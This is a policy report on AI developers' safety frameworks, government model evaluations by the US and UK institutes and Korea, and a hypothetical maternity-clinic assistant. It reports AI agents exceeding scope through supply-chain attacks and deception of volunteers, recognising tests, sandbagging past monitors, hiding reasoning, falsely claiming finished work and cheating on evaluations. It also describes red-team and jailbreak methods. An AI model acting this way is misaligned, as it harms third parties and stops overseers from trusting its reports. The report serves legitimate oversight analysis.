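In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written for the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI explained that it could deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. It also tracked persuasion as a category of risk. Two months later it rewrote the framework and stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The Decoder noted that OpenAI could now also adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards,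 provided that overall risk did not rise.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it judged that its Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared to release it with stronger safeguards. This did not necessarily break the 2025 rule, because that rule scored risk after safeguards, while the Critical level describes what the model can do. But a minister who read the security paper in May 2025 could not have told from it how OpenAI would handle such a model.

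OpenAI also wants to write *safety cases*, structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, as the aviation and nuclear power industries do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star", and at the end of September the company was still working on the framework for them. Legal requirements can apparently lead a company to produce a document sooner. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices correspond to new legal requirements, including those of California and the European Union. It was not written to satisfy other countries' laws.

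Anthropic has revised its commitments too. Its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be sure of safety. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and one executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates Anthropic's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, and its published safety goals are "not hard commitments".

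Under the same policy, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose any changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so a host country may get no advance notice. The policy had nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months, though most of the changes were small. The officer also reviews whether major deployment partnerships fit the policy, but no government has a matching right to block a policy change that does not fit its partnership.

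Anthropic's defenders have a reasonable case. The person who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy, and that people had wrongly come to see it as a binding promise to pause unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, concludes that honesty about constraints is better, on balance, than commitments a company will not keep. The new version also requires a public risk report every three to six months and, roughly once a year, an outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures. A host government can accept all this and still conclude that an agreement relying on a developer's framework should name the version and date, and specify what happens when the text changes.

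Around the beginning of December 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested that all developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of shared capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. This is close to safety by design, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what governments would do. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code.

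### An invented example: an assistant for maternity clinics

All these frameworks deal with catastrophic or severe harm, such as weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. A model could pass every evaluation under them without anyone checking whether it gives a pregnant woman sound advice in her own language.

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI assistant for its maternity clinics. (The country, system and figures are invented.) People there speak two languages, and four in five questions come in the more common one. A local contractor builds the assistant on a foreign developer's model. It answers pregnant women's questions from the national guidelines, looks up their appointments and passes difficult cases to a midwife. The ministry could write only "the assistant will be safe by design" into its agreement, or it could write six requirements.

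| Requirement | Pass mark | Owner | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise danger signs, such as heavy bleeding | Sends the woman to urgent care in at least 98% of test cases in each language, and in every case on a short list of emergencies | The ministry's chief midwife | New model version, instructions or clinical guideline |
| Give equally good answers in both languages | Midwives score the answers against the guideline; the languages come within 3 percentage points of each other | The contractor | New model version or guideline |
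| Refuse rarely and openly | Wrongly refuses at most 1% of proper questions in either language; every refusal is labelled and gives the clinic's phone number | The developer | Any change to the filters, and otherwise every month |
| Protect patients' records | Testers never obtain another woman's record, even with instructions hidden in an uploaded document | The contractor | New tool, database or permission |
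| Hand over to a midwife | A midwife answers 95% of handovers within 10 minutes during opening hours | The regional health authority | New clinic or change in staffing |
| Withdraw the assistant | A named official switches it off everywhere within 30 minutes, and the clinics work by phone and on paper for a day | The ministry's digital director | New host or supplier, and otherwise every six months |

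The words "in each language" matter a great deal. Say that in March the assistant catches 99% of danger signs in the common language and 98% in the other, and passes. In June the developer updates the model, and the figures become 99.5% and 93%. Because most questions come in the common language, the overall rate is still 98.2%, and a ministry that looked only at the total would see a pass. In the less common language, the assistant now misses 7 danger signs in 100 instead of 2. (How much such figures mean depends on how many test cases the midwives wrote.)

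The ministry and its midwives also have to choose the pass marks, and no developer's framework will help with that. The sensible starting point is how well the clinics do now. If midwives on the existing phone line catch 95% of danger signs, requiring 99.9% from the assistant could keep it from women who would be safer with it. But 98% may be too low if the midwives already catch nearly every danger sign. The ministry and midwives have to set the marks before they see the results, or they will be tempted to set them at whatever the assistant scored.

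The developer is responsible for only one of the six requirements, but three of them call for a new test when it changes the model or the filters. The ministry will not know to test again unless the developer tells it about these changes, so the contract should require notice. The monthly test of refusals exists because filters can change without notice. A ministry that cannot get notice of new model versions would have to repeat the other tests on a schedule too.

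The table does not cover the security of the weights because the ministry cannot test it. The ministry would have to rely on the developer's word or an auditor's.

### Is the principle too vague to breach?

Safety by design, as agreements and company papers now describe it, is too vague for anyone to breach. A company that held a single risk meeting before launch could truthfully say that it had thought about safety while building the product. Howell questions whether safety by design is feasible at all in an uncertain world. The eSafety version asks companies to anticipate harms, but a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer cannot list them all or foresee what will go wrong in each. Anthropic similarly admits in its policy on catastrophic risks that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may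 have very different ideas of what counts as a good risk assessment.

Defenders of broad principles reply that detailed rules go out of date. A law that required a particular kind of filter in 2024 might now force developers to maintain a useless one. *Outcome-based standards* are meant to avoid both problems by specifying the result and letting the maker choose the method. In crash tests, for example, a manufacturer can use any steel that protects the dummy. The clinic requirements don't mention training methods either, so a developer could meet them with a better model, a better filter or a simpler assistant that hands more cases to midwives.

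This kind of standard has weaknesses. Someone outside the company has to measure the results. A developer that knows the questions can train a model for them, so the midwives would have to keep their questions secret and write new ones. Outcomes are also a poor guide to rare disasters. A ministry can count missed danger signs, but it can't wait for attacks to learn how often stolen models lead to them. For those risks, a host government has to judge the developer's reasoning and evidence, and OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

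The objection is therefore right about the phrase "safety by design" but too pessimistic about the principle. Before launch, a government can write down the results it expects from the deployed system, the pass marks, and who is responsible for each result, much as CISA did for software when it asked for measurable actions. For the severe risks, it can ask to see the developer's safety case and the version of the framework behind it, although few governments employ people who could judge either. The developer may think 98% is the wrong pass mark for danger signs, but once it has agreed to that figure, both sides can check whether the assistant reached it.

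## How a government evaluation of a developer's model is carried out

Testing whether a model could break into a company's network takes security specialists, a lot of computing time and usually the developer's help. Midwives can mark a clinic assistant's answers, but they can't run this kind of test on the model underneath. Most public knowledge of such tests comes from two government bodies, the American centre (now CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

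An evaluation starts with an agreement on access and may end with a published report. Governments and companies like to call the whole process "joint", although at most steps one side does the work and has the last word. In American and British practice, the work divides roughly like this:

| Step | What each side contributes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | The developer offers access; the institute accepts conditions | Both, and either can walk away |
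| Model version | The developer picks a version and supplies it | Developer |
| Choice of hazards | The institute follows its remit; the developer may suggest topics | Mostly the institute |
| Test design | The institute builds the tasks; the developer may explain how its system works | Institute |
| Drawing out full ability | The developer turns safeguards off; the institute supplies tools, instructions and computing time | Both |
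| Scoring | The institute counts successes and reads the logs | Institute |
| Private feedback | The institute reports weaknesses to the developer | Institute |
| Fixes | The developer changes the model or the system around it | Developer |
| Publication | Each side may publish its own account | Unclear from the public documents |
| Release | The institute can advise | Developer |

"Joint" can also mean that two governments evaluate a model together. The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together in December 2024, according to AISI. Larger groups of countries have also run joint exercises.

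### The access agreement

In August 2024 the American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda set out how the institute would receive major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

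On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and that a spokesperson confirmed those with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under "updated MOUs". By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that evaluators from other parts of government may take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes such testing as routine, which is more than NIST announced.

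Neither NIST announcement mentions a minimum testing period, a right to publish or a power to delay a release, though the agreements themselves may include such terms. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026. Five weeks later the White House had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A foreign government that wanted to copy the American arrangements would therefore have few published terms to work from.

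British access is voluntary too, and a developer that has supplied one model can decline to supply the next. Anthropic declined to supply Mythos 5.1 to AISI in September 2026, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

### What the evaluator gets to see

Once the two sides have agreed, what an evaluator can conclude depends on what the developer supplies, switches off and hands over.

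| Access | What the evaluator can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released system behaves with its safeguards on | What the model could do without them |
| Early interface | The same, while the developer still has time to fix problems | Whether the released version is identical |
| Reduced safeguards | What the model can do for someone who gets past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
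| Reasoning traces | Whether the model noticed the test, or considered an action off limits | Whether the written reasoning leaves something out |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer trained the model on similar tests, and how the safeguards work | Whatever the developer keeps back |

An evaluator needs no agreement with the developer when anyone can download the model's weights. The American and British institutes jointly assessed one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026.

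Testers also need the finished product to find flaws outside the model. In July 2025 a team from the American centre looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. Early access helped the team understand the product before it attacked the released version. The team found two previously unknown weaknesses that, under certain circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought that OpenAI's protections made the weaknesses useless. They then combined the weaknesses with a method of hijacking the agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A test of the model alone would probably have missed this, because the two weaknesses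 were in the product around it.

Testing with the safeguards off shows whether a model can help with an attack at all. Its filters against that attack matter much only if it can, and in that case someone has to test them separately. By December 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. However, the time its testers needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on many kinds of forbidden request, had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

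*Reasoning traces* are the notes a model writes to itself while it works on a task. They can show that a model considered whether it had permission before it acted, which an evaluator could only guess from the action. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had such traces for GPT-6 Astra but not for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's rate of recognising tests with that of the older GPT-5.5. The traces are also becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra tends to write shorter traces and has more control over what it puts in them. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write less. Finding nothing suspicious in Astra's traces is therefore less reassuring than it would be for an earlier model.

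Internal documents matter because they can show whether a developer trained a model on something very like the test. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training, information an outsider could not have worked out by questioning the model.

### Testing what a model can do: Claude Mythos Preview

An institute chooses which hazards to test for largely according to its remit. The American centre concentrates on national security, while AISI covers similar ground and also studies how models behave when nobody has asked them to do anything wrong. Both have published a good deal about cyberattacks, perhaps partly because a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded, whereas nobody can safely test instructions for making a pathogen.

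AISI's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 illustrates the design. The first part used *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. AISI's collection has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, and no model had completed any of these before April 2025.

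Tasks like these test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to string many steps together, so AISI also built a *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. This range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

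The evaluator then has to bring out the model's full ability, which specialists call *elicitation*. AISI explicitly told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and let it process up to 100 million *tokens* (short chunks of text) per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens to save money would have underestimated the model's ability. Any claim that a model "cannot" do something should therefore state the token budget used in the test.

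Scores are imprecise because they come from few attempts. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the usual 95% interval). *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from three to six could be luck. The new version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress. Either way, the April result was out of date within about a month.

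Evaluators also have to read the logs to check how a model succeeded, because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may not have the skill the test is supposed to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI qualified its April result because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

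AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a way in. In results published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it finished (an infrastructure fault cut short another), and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

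AISI regards its results as a minimum, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve them. But a fault in the simulated router gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, which made the test easier. The range also had no security team to notice an intruder, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Still, it seems that a range meant to last for months no longer separates the best models from one another.

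### Testing what a model does unasked: GPT-6 Astra

A capable model poses a different risk if it does not stay within its instructions. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would attack systems it had no permission to access.

AISI gave Astra a difficult security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The whole environment was simulated, with other language models writing the reply to every command Astra issued, so Astra could not reach a real network or person. AISI watched for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people will install. It based the test on recent cases of models trying this on real open-source projects.

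In its summary of AISI's findings, OpenAI reports that Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, and it made honest contributions to a project to win trust before submitting malicious code. When AISI rewrote the instructions to forbid internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

AISI's own post, published on 28 September, gave a higher figure. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The 12% and 29.2% figures may come from different sets of runs, since AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published its summary. Most of the attacks seem to have happened when the instructions did not clearly exclude the internet, so the article's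 headline fits only the less common cases.

The drop from 12% to 0.4% makes this behaviour less worrying, because it shows that operators can prevent nearly all of it by writing clearer instructions. Still, operators often forget to list everything an agent must not do, and a careful human contractor wouldn't need to be told not to attack strangers. Astra also does not seem to have simply overlooked what was in scope. In a set of runs chosen because they were likely to produce such behaviour, it always gave scope some consideration in its reasoning traces. It often asked the user for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

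The finding also seems to conflict with OpenAI's own tests, in which the company replayed about 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. On AISI's test, Astra did worse than Sol. Both results can be true, because ordinary coding work offers few reasons to attack anyone. Astra is also better at hacking, so it may complete attacks that Sol would have failed to carry out. But a government that had seen only OpenAI's results would have concluded that the new model was safer than the old one, without knowing about the exception.

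The test may not show how Astra would behave in real use, because Astra may not have believed the environment was real. In its traces, Astra often noted that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only when it has recognised a simulation, and AISI could not rule this out. However, AISI pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before acting on real systems, so a model's belief that it is in a test provides little protection.

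### Feedback, fixes and publication

After scoring, the institute normally tells the developer first, in private, because attackers could use a published weakness that nobody has fixed. OpenAI says its work with the two institutes in 2025 included "rapid feedback loops" to resolve vulnerabilities. This suited the ChatGPT Agent flaws well, since they were specific faults that engineers could repair. A tendency to exceed instructions is harder to fix, because the developer may have to retrain the model and then test whether the training worked.

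The developer decides what to change. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and that is an accurate description of the institutes' influence.

A finding can become public in the developer's system card or in the institute's own report. In a system card, the developer decides how prominent the finding will be. OpenAI's overview at the start of the Astra card called the model better aligned than Sol, and the supply-chain attacks do not appear until section 8.8. AISI published its post 25 days later.

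It is unclear who can veto publication, because neither NIST's announcements nor the British memoranda give a developer a veto or an institute a right to publish. AISI has published findings unfavourable to OpenAI and Anthropic, so either the companies have no veto or they chose not to use it. Even without a veto, developers have some influence, because an institute that depends on their goodwill for access to the next model has a reason to word its report on the last one gently.

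Governments can also withhold results. Officials cannot publish classified findings without permission, and the American centre has stopped publishing its research. When NIST announced that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, it did not name the models. A foreign ministry cannot tell from the announcement whether a model it uses was evaluated, or how it performed.

### Where the process breaks

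Lack of time is probably the most ordinary problem. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could read its reasoning on only two of them. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and the model so often recognised tests. Government testers may get longer, but Astra's successful Zero Energy runs took a median of 42.6 hours. In three days, an evaluator could start many such runs in parallel, but would not have time to find a faulty router, repair it and start again.

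A model's ability to recognise a test is a deeper problem, because more time does not necessarily solve it. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, while GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the high setting. The test environment itself can reveal that a test is under way. In April 2026 AISI described how an agent in one of its *sandboxes* (sealed-off computing environments) had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite countermeasures AISI had taken beforehand.

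A model that detects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or worse if it infers that its actions have no consequences. In a capability test, it could deliberately do badly to hide a skill, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without its monitors detecting it, at least when told to try.

Evaluators can partly address the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. They can build tests from real work, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks, although Astra still showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 9.6% of those, compared with 2.8% for Sol. They can also exclude every run in which a model mentions being tested and check whether the result holds. When OpenAI did this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check can't exclude runs in which a model recognises the test without writing that down.

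### When a test reaches real people

Evaluations sometimes cause damage or come close to it. In July 2026 AISI carried out 122 test runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. It had switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers* (filters that block hacking requests) and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine.

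In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

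AISI had given the agents internet access, and they did not break out of their sandbox. Its monitoring was not designed for real-time use during an evaluation. Mistakes in some of the instructions also led an agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within scope. This explains only part of what happened, because other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

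Accounts differ somewhat on how clear the limits were. OpenAI notes that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. AISI acknowledges that it had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. Both accounts can be right, and AISI's later experiment with Astra suggests that telling the agents this explicitly would have made a difference.

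AISI has since promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and extra checks that a task can be solved as intended. It ran Zero Energy without internet access. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for third-party testing, CyberScoop reported. In October the American centre and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers and evaluators. These include allowing agents to reach only approved network addresses and assuming that agents will often find and exploit a misconfiguration, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A test range without internet access is safer but less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet.

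AISI has more experience with unreleased models than almost anyone, yet it ran a dangerous test with the wrong monitoring. A country's first testing body might do better to begin with tests that keep the safeguards on and need no outside connection.

### No power to stop a release

A developer does not have to delay a release, even when a well-run evaluation produces alarming results. OpenAI published AISI's early findings on GPT-6.2 Astra the day it released the model, while AISI was still trying to work out whether Astra attacked only when it believed it was in a simulation. AISI published the Zero Energy results about two weeks after the model went on sale, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that it had launched the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests.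 The test may well have influenced those safeguards, but neither institute has a published power to order a delay.

Some people would defend this arrangement on the grounds that developers now hand over unreleased models and turn off the filters because they trust the testers, and might offer much less to a body that could block a launch. They could also argue that a result obtained with safeguards off is a poor reason on its own to ban a product that people will use with safeguards on. Medicines regulators, however, can refuse approval, and drug companies still give them trial data because they cannot sell the drug without it. A power to stop releases would probably make developers more guarded in conversation, but it could also let the regulator demand what developers now provide voluntarily.

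Without that power, an institute has to persuade the developer, inform its own government or warn the public. The British Prime Minister received the Zero Energy findings before they were published. A host government without such an institute may first learn of them from the news, after its own ministries have started using the model.

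## Which tests fall to the developer, its home government and the host country

Usually the developer and its home government test the model for severe dangers, and the host country tests whether a system built on that model handles the local language, follows local rules and does its job. This split arose without anyone planning it, because the developer and its home government have access to the model before release, while local officials know what a benefits form or a rental scam looks like in their country.

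The table shows the usual arrangement for an American developer's model in a country with a small AI safety institute or none. Britain also works on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

| Subject | Who does the work | Who sees the result | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Developer and home government | Developer and home government; the host reads what they publish | Developer; the home government, if it uses its legal powers |
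| Safeguards | Developer, home government and outside testers the developer invites | Developer and testers; the host reads what they publish | Developer |
| Local language and culture | Host's institute, universities and companies, sometimes with the developer | Host and developer; the public sometimes, often without model names | Developer, by retraining; the host, by not buying |
| Deployed application | Host ministry and its contractor | Host ministry and its contractor | Host ministry, which can change it or switch it off |
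| Data protection | Developer and cloud company run the controls; the host checks what it can | Mostly the developer and cloud company | Developer; the host, as buyer or regulator |
| Updates | Developer; the host only if it notices the change | Developer | Developer |
| Incidents | Developer's monitoring staff and the victim's security staff | Whoever detects the incident, then anyone they tell | Developer can stop the model; the victim can repair its systems |
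| Release decision | Developer, sometimes after a home government review | Everyone, on release day | Developer; the home government, if it uses its legal powers |

Data protection depends on the developer as well as the host country. Most countries have laws on it, but the developer can change its terms. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had a good reason, and it admitted that the change hurt it with customers. A clinic that had promised to delete patients' questions the same day would have had to break that promise or use another model. Some buyers get terms on where their data stays. Hanwha Solutions, a Korean energy and chemicals company, uses Claude through Amazon's cloud under strict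 requirements to keep data in the region, according to Anthropic (2026). Such terms don't necessarily limit how long a company keeps the data or who may read it.

### Korea's share of the testing

In June 2026 South Korea signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic within about two days of each other. It had already signed one with Google DeepMind in April.

The Korea AI Safety Institute itself signed the OpenAI memorandum. According to the science ministry's statement, summarised in MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026), the two will share methods and benchmarks for evaluating AI in high-risk sectors. They will also exchange technical information to develop evaluations that reflect the Korean language and Korean society, and work on international standards. These commitments don't include a test. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026), in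 ZDNet Korea, is more definite. It reports that the institute and OpenAI will jointly test for safety and for *hallucinations* (false statements that a model presents as fact), using Korean-language data that the institute built itself. This would be a proper joint evaluation, and a sensible one, because it would combine OpenAI's knowledge of its model with the institute's knowledge of Korea.

Anthropic signed an agreement with South Korea's science ministry. DigitalToday (2026) reports that they will assess how people might misuse models in Korean, red-team autonomous agents, and look for AI vulnerabilities, including in the financial sector. Anthropic's announcement covers less than the ministry's. It includes the Korean-language evaluations and the exchange of information on cyber threats, but omits the red-teaming of agents. Anthropic's earlier announcement in Canberra went beyond what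 it had signed there.

Korean-language evaluation involves writing cases about local circumstances as well as translating English questions. *XL-SafetyBench*, a benchmark published in June 2026, has 5,500 test cases written for ten countries. AIM Intelligence (2026), a company that sells AI safety tools and helped build the benchmark, says it has tested 37 models on them. The Korean institute was one of the ten institutions involved. Some cases concern fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean system in which a tenant pays a large lump-sum deposit. A model can look safe on such a case by refusing to answer without recognising the fraud, which AIM Intelligence calls the "Illusion of Safety". That model may well help when someone words the request differently.

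Another benchmark, KSAFE-MM, suggests that a country can build local tests with fairly little labour. The telecoms company KT and Korea University made 14,135 test items that combine text and images, and tried them on 12 models, according to 서, in *KT, 한국형 AI 안전성 평가 기준 공개…전세사기·독도 이슈 반영*. One part adapts worldwide dangers to Korean culture, and the other covers Korean matters such as rental fraud and the dispute over the Dokdo islands. The researchers automated the whole process, from collecting sensitive topics to writing jailbreaks, and then used the same method for Japanese. A government with few evaluators could perhaps copy this, but it would still need people who know the country to check the questions for local dangers the software missed.

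Testing a model's ability in Korean is a separate task. In October 2026 researchers at Seoul National University published a test of 9,396 questions in seven areas, including science, mathematics and literature. 서 (2026) reports in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* that a foreign model came first in every area. The best foreign model led the best Korean model by under 4 percentage points in basic science but by nearly 24 in common sense and context. At least one of the Korean companies has since released a newer model. The results show what a Korean ministry would give up by avoiding foreign models, but they don't show that those models are safer.

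The Korean government can't stop an American developer from releasing a model, but it can limit its own use of foreign models through what it buys. In its public service "AI for Everyone", due to launch on 15 December 2026, each group of companies must use its own Korean models for at least half of all usage and other Korean companies' models for at least another 30%. This leaves at most 20% for foreign models, which the government won't pay for, according to IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*.

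Disclosure of the results is a weaker point. In May 2026 the Korean institute listed 42 models it had tested over 16 months and the topics of the tests, but gave no scores. On 15 June it published its first detailed report, on tests with Singapore of whether AI agents leak data. Agents that were good at their tasks did not necessarily handle data safely, and some claimed to have finished a job without running the tool it required. These are useful warnings for any ministry that wants to use an agent, but the report calls the models A, B and C, so the ministry cannot tell which one to avoid.

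The institute's director, Kim Myungjoo, told ZDNet Korea that it would now publish as much as possible unless the company involved refused, and that it might still withhold some names. A developer can therefore stop the publication of results from a test that Korean officials carried out. Published results under either June memorandum are hard to find, and the Singapore report came out just before both memorandums.

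Korea would also like to do more of the testing for severe dangers. In May 2026 its science ministry asked Anthropic to share information to help Korea fix security flaws, and considered seeking access to the Mythos model through the Korean institute, according to *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (Asia Business Daily, 2026). By September Kim was talking about Korea evaluating models for the United States and China if the two ever wanted a third country to do it. He called this a hope for now, because Korea would first need the technology and the evaluation skills, according to *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026). He rated Britain as the most advanced and said his institute had spent two years trying to catch up. But access to a model like Mythos also depends on the US government.

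### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its third section gives federal agencies 60 days to set up two things (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

One is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The section doesn't cover biological weapons or models that exceed their instructions.

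The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline suggested 90 days. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer five and still be within the framework.

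The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST, the parent body of the American testing centre, has only a consultative role. The order doesn't name the centre or specify how the classified process fits with the centre's agreements with developers.

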